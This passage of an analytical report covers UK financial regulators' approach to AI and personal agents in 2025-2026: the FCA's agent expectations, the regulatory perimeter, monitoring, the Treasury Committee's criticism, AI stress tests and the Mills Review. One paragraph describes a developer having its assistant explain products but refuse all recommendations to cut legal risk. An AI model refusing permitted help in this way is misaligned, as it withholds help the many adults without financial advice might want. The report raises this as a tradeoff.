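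Requiring her approval might not have helped. If the agent had shown her "24% now, 10% after the switch" and asked her to confirm, she would probably have said yes.

### The regulators' statements of autumn 2026

By October 2026 the regulators were preparing for products from large technology companies. On 30 October the DRCF's joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what each of the four regulators was doing about them.

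On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the Minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and on what they expect of firms launching these products. The regulators also complained that, although some firms had approached them early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Tom Loosemore, who writes on digital government, linked the letter to Meta's personal agent, Muse, and criticised ministers for having no published position on agents that use public services for citizens.

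Muse already had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, confirmed Muse's UK launch on 24 November. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The scheme covers personal data and doesn't settle whether Muse needs the FCA's permission for anything it does with money.

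The FCA published its own expectations the same day in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) noted that they came right after Meta announced the rollout. Albu reports that the FCA was most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA addressed three groups.

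Regulated firms have the same responsibility for an agent as for any other AI they use. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. They should also consider the resilience of their commercial partners. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms need to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have handed over. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA similarly says, in its examples of good and poor practice, that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

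Technology providers and social media platforms must work out whether their agents' activities require authorisation. The FCA said that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it, and that it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, backed by operational safeguards. Companies that are unsure can use the FCA's support services before they launch.

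The third group is firms that receive instructions from a customer's agent, where the page covered newer issues. A bank should be able to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

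That leaves each bank with the difficult choice of whether to accept an agent's request. Suppose an agent asks to move £5,000 to a rival's savings account. The bank has good reason to be cautious, because a fraudster's agent could send an identical request, but it also has a commercial reason to refuse, since it would lose the deposit. Mills found that general standards for connecting AI to outside services, such as the Model Context Protocol, lacked strong guarantees of identity and clear records of what a customer had authorised. Until banks have a common way to check both, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a bank refused a request to prevent fraud or to keep the deposit, and the same agent may work with one bank but not another.

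In separate guidance, the FCA told consumers they could approve each transaction or let an agent act within set limits. It also encouraged them to find out what protection they would have if something went wrong. Given the survey results, many consumers will need help finding this out.

### Where the perimeter is unclear

An assistant does not need FCA authorisation to explain what an interest rate is, but a company probably does need it if its agent starts payments from customers' bank accounts. These cases are fairly clear, but it is harder to tell whether authorisation is needed when the same assistant answers both general and personal questions.

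If a user asks an AI assistant where to put £20,000, an explanation of how shares differ from savings accounts is general information. If the assistant remembers the user's age, salary and pension from earlier conversations and names a particular fund, the answer looks much more like regulated advice, even though the developer may not have designed a financial product. Albu reports that the FCA acknowledged these questions can be complex, especially where language models rely on personalised context. An assistant might give regulated advice in only one conversation out of a million, and the FCA has not said how many such conversations there would have to be before the developer needed authorisation.

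Business Quarter reports that an app that initially only presents financial information could later gain functions that bring it within the regulatory perimeter, so a developer needs to reassess whether the app falls within it as it adds features. The FCA says it will keep assessing such services as they change, but it cannot easily anticipate new features if the developer has no licence and therefore no regular dealings with it.

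The FCA warned that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", as quoted by Professional Adviser. Disclaimers are a weak way to mark that boundary. If calling a company a technology provider does not change what its agent does, then writing "this is not financial advice" under a personal recommendation presumably does not either.

Some of the influence AI assistants have may fall outside the FCA's perimeter. If millions of people ask an assistant which banks are good and it usually names the same three, it could affect competition more than most advertising does. Mills warned that, because the law regulates particular activities, general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight. The FCA can explain how it interprets the perimeter, but only Parliament can change it. A cautious developer can lower its legal risk by having its assistant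 explain products but refuse to recommend any. That would also withhold much of the help that the 91% of adults who get no financial advice in a year might want.

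## What did the FCA say it would watch, and was that enough?

Because the FCA chose not to write rules for AI, it needs to notice if the existing ones stop working. In its April 2024 AI Update, the FCA promised to monitor the adoption of AI closely, look for changes that affected consumers and markets, and keep reviewing whether the rules needed to change. It also said it would watch for effects on the whole market, including cyber risk, financial instability and growing links between firms.

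Goodwin's *The FCA AI Update* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists seven priorities in the FCA's plan for the following 12 months. The first was to understand how firms used AI, because the FCA wanted evidence before it considered new rules. It also planned to build on existing rules, work with other regulators in the UK and abroad, help firms test AI safely, use more AI itself, and study other developments such as deepfakes and quantum computing. The FCA said it might consider changing the rules "if needed", but it set no thresholds and did not explain what finding would show the need.

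### What the monitoring has produced

| What the FCA promised | Main means | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how firms use AI | Surveys with the Bank of England | Third survey in November 2024, fourth in October 2026 |
| Watch for effects across the market | AI Consortium, a forum run with the Bank | Workshop on reliance on a few AI providers |
| Help firms test AI safely | AI Lab, including AI Live Testing | First group of test firms from October 2025; applications for a second from January 2026 |
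| Keep the rules under review | AI Input Zone, talks with firms, Mills Review | No AI-specific rules; examples of good and poor practice in October 2026 |
| Work with other UK regulators | DRCF | Discussion paper on agents in March 2026, joint statement in October |
| Use AI in its own work | Detection of scam websites, market surveillance | Stated aim of becoming an "agentic regulator" |

The surveys are the most substantial of these results. Without them, the regulators would not know that firms now buy most of their important AI systems from outside. But the surveys are infrequent. The regulators published the third on 21 November 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey*, and the fourth 23 months later. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable of their time) released between starting work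 in late 2025 and publishing in July 2026. Surveys also depend on what firms know. If a bank's chatbot gives 2% of customers a wrong answer about charges and few of them complain, the bank may honestly report that the chatbot works well.

The FCA launched the AI Lab in October 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Through one part of it, the AI Input Zone, the FCA spent three months collecting views on promising uses of AI, barriers to adoption and whether the rules were adequate. The law firm Ropes & Gray says the FCA later used it to gather examples of good and poor practice. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and AI tools for experiments, and AI Spotlight showcases what firms are trying, according to the trade publication FOW (2026).

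AI Live Testing is the closest the FCA comes to watching AI deal with real customers. Firms test their systems in live markets with support from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reports that early uses included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling. In September 2025 the FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, or roughly 20 firms at most, though it might accept more. It promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. Because all the firms volunteered, the FCA may learn a lot about how careful firms test their AI but will learn less about careless firms.

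The FCA did not always act on the problems its monitoring found. In 2025 it spoke to around 140 firms about cyber threats and emerging technology. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), it reported the following April that firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' AI activities fitted their own risk frameworks. The FCA set no additional expectations. Six months later, the fourth survey found that most firms still relied on their suppliers' assurances.

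### The Treasury Committee's charge

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, plus letters from six major AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January 2026.

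The Committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It said they were "not doing enough to manage the risks", as quoted in Jones (2026), *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. According to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026), the Committee's concerns included decisions that customers could not understand, the exclusion of disadvantaged people, unregulated advice from tools such as ChatGPT, and more fraud.

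The FCA had already run surveys and opened a testing programme, so "wait and see" is a little unfair. But most of that work collected information or helped a few firms, and other firms still had to work out for themselves what the rules required. The FCA's defence, as summarised in Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, was that its rulebook was flexible enough. The Consumer Duty, for example, could steer firms towards telling customers about their use of AI and away from discriminating against vulnerable people. That defence is reasonable for a bank's lending model but not for unregulated advice from a chatbot, because the Duty, however flexible, does not apply to a developer outside the regulatory perimeter.

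The Committee set the FCA a deadline of the end of 2026 to explain, in practical guidance, what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers need to understand the technology (BusinessWorld, *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*). The FCA promised more guidance after the report, and in June it said it would publish examples covering governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability (Plenitude Consulting, *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement*, 2026). Ropes & Gray described the FCA's response to the Committee as "incremental".

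The Treasury has since designated nine critical third parties, including the largest cloud companies but no company that is mainly a model developer. In its AI Update, the FCA had suggested that the regime's proposed rules were broad enough to cover "the systemic use of a common AI model", including problems with biased data or unreliable models. The lack of developers on the list therefore seems to reflect caution about using the regime more than doubt about whether it could apply to them.

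By early 2026 the government had also appointed two AI Champions for financial services, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* describes their job as advising the Treasury on high-impact uses and engaging with regulators. The appointments may help adoption, but the Committee had complained about risk.

### What an AI stress test would add

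The Committee also urged the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests designed for AI, so that firms would be better prepared if automated systems set off a market shock, BusinessWorld reports. In an ordinary stress test, regulators invent a severe recession and ask each bank to calculate its losses. An AI version would require firms to run their models, because staff may not be able to predict what those models would do.

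Suppose the regulators test ten investment funds' models with the same false news report that a large bank is in trouble. Each model sells £200 million of the bank's bonds, an amount its fund considers manageable. Only the regulators, who can add up the orders, see that £2 billion of bonds would reach the market at once. They then estimate how far the price would fall and rerun the test at the new price. The shock fades if the models start buying, but if they sell more, the regulators have found a spiral that no fund could have seen alone.

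None of the FCA's existing tools does this. Live Testing examines the systems of individual firms, and a survey can show that several funds use the same model but not how they would trade in a panic. The Mills Review could not do it either, because it excluded wholesale markets, where most such selling would happen. According to Credit Connect's *FCA review to consider how AI impacts financial services*, the FCA was studying AI in those markets separately. The FCA's main AI publications of October and November 2026 covered firms' practice, the survey and agents, but not a market-wide test.

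A stress test also has limits, because a model may behave differently in a real crisis and the next update could make the result out of date. Even so, of the Committee's recommendations, stress testing would give the regulators the most new information.

### The good practice paper of October 2026

On 19 October 2026, ten weeks before the Committee's deadline, the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. The examples came from meetings with industry, the FCA's supervision of firms, and the AI Lab, including Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. So the Lab had begun to provide examples for firms that had not taken part in it.

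According to LawFuel, the paper covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first two correspond to the subjects the Committee had asked for guidance on. LawFuel adds that firms had welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but found it hard to apply existing rules to new and untested uses.

The industry disagreed on how much help it wanted. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission to Mills, asked for "targeted clarity" on particular uses, especially those involving unregulated technology providers. Some of the trade body's members saw value in non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. A paper of examples is closer to what the first group wanted, although its basis in supervision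 should reassure the second.

The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). A bank can reduce its own reliance by keeping staff who can do the work without the model, testing an alternative before it needs one, and not using a model for an essential service if it cannot check that model. But it cannot create more suppliers, and if every bank chooses the same backup, the whole market may still depend on two companies.

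The paper does not change the law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarised the FCA's position as no new AI rules. The FCA would therefore have to show that a firm broke an existing rule, not just that it departed from an example. But the examples could matter as evidence. If the FCA had described a check as good practice and a bank left it out, the bank would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to do more.

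For the same reason, the paper only partly explains what counts as reasonable steps for a senior manager. Examples of good practice show what a capable firm did, which may be well above the minimum, and examples of poor practice show what to avoid. A manager whose controls fall between the two still has to use judgement.

Lawyers expect closer scrutiny. LawFuel's article advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and prepare to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA could turn to supervision and enforcement after detecting failings at more than 200 companies. These warnings can be reconciled with Rathi's promise to intervene only in egregious cases. With so many firms involved, supervisors will probably ask most of them to fix their controls, and the FCA can save enforcement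 for those that ignored a clear warning.

Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone called the findings a reminder that AI "is not a regulatory free pass" in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. He thought insurers would need different controls for different uses. That is sensible, because a tool that summarises meetings can do much less harm than one that helps decide whether to pay a claim.

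The FCA last modified the paper's web page on 1 December, so firms that did their comparison in October should check it against the current version. In November the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real-world examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities. Such examples can encourage hesitant firms to try AI, but firms deciding which controls they need will learn at least as much from examples of failure.

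### The Mills Review's verdict and recommendations

The October paper covered how firms use AI now, while the Mills Review considered the longer term and how regulators might need to change. Its final report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings with firms, technology companies, academics, consumer groups and regulators. The report appeared in July, less than six months after the Treasury Committee's criticism.

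Mills concluded that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted to know how to apply the rules as their systems became more autonomous. They had not asked for a different framework, and no firm argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman therefore expected the Regime and the Consumer Duty to stay as they were, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

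That verdict calls for some caution. Mills had helped to build the Consumer Duty, and acknowledged this in the foreword. Existing firms have already paid to comply with the current rules, so they have little reason to ask for others. But the review also found that the risks of shared AI fall outside the framework for supervising individual firms, as HSF Kramer, another law firm, noted. The framework can be sound for a bank's own conduct and still miss what happens between banks, or at companies the FCA does not regulate.

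The seven recommendations mostly address those gaps. Some of the FCA's later steps match them closely, and others are only a start.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | Closest FCA step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter | General-purpose AI can shape financial decisions without clear oversight | A review of the perimeter, due within three to six months |
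| Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight | Shared models and suppliers create risks that no single firm can see | Joint statement and letter to ministers with the other DRCF regulators |
| Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the frameworks | Firms are unsure how accountability works when AI acts more independently | October paper on good practice; November page on agents |
| Scale up the AI Lab | Firms need help to develop and test AI models and systems | Platform of AI examples |
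| Enable the foundations for agentic finance | Banks lack a common way to check an agent's identity and authority | Request that firms be able to recognise agents and know what customers have consented to |
| Build an AI-enabled supervisory model | Supervisors need to find patterns across many firms | Aim of becoming an "agentic regulator" |
| Develop a public-interest AI service for financial capability | Many people get no advice, and good tools may be unequally available | Consumer guidance on using agents |

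Mills, who was about to leave the FCA, let its Board and executives make the decisions. Rusu gave a speech on the day of the October paper, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to LawFuel, Rusu confirmed in the speech that the FCA was building the recommendations into its current work. The last row of the table is the furthest from completion. Guidance tells people to find out what protection they have, but a public service could answer their questions about debt or pensions without earning a commission.

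The perimeter review has the clearest timetable, three to six months from the publication of the Mills Review, which is October 2026 to January 2027. In July, Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reported that the FCA was considering whether tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under regulatory oversight. The FCA's November page on agents explained where the existing boundary lies, which is useful to developers, but did not settle whether that boundary is in the right place.

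AI-enabled supervision could make the biggest difference to monitoring. Mills called it a necessity and said it would support human supervisors rather than replace them. The FCA was already using tools to detect and sort possible scam websites. In its AI Update, it credited them with raising the number of warnings it issued from 1,410 in 2021 to 1,882 in 2022, even though it received fewer reports. However, it is much easier to confirm that a website is fake than that a loan refusal was unfair.

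The FCA would also have to choose its own suppliers carefully. If it checks lenders' decisions with the same foundation model the lenders used, it may repeat their mistakes and report no problems. It could reduce this risk by using a different developer's model and having people examine a random sample of cases, including those the model had not flagged.
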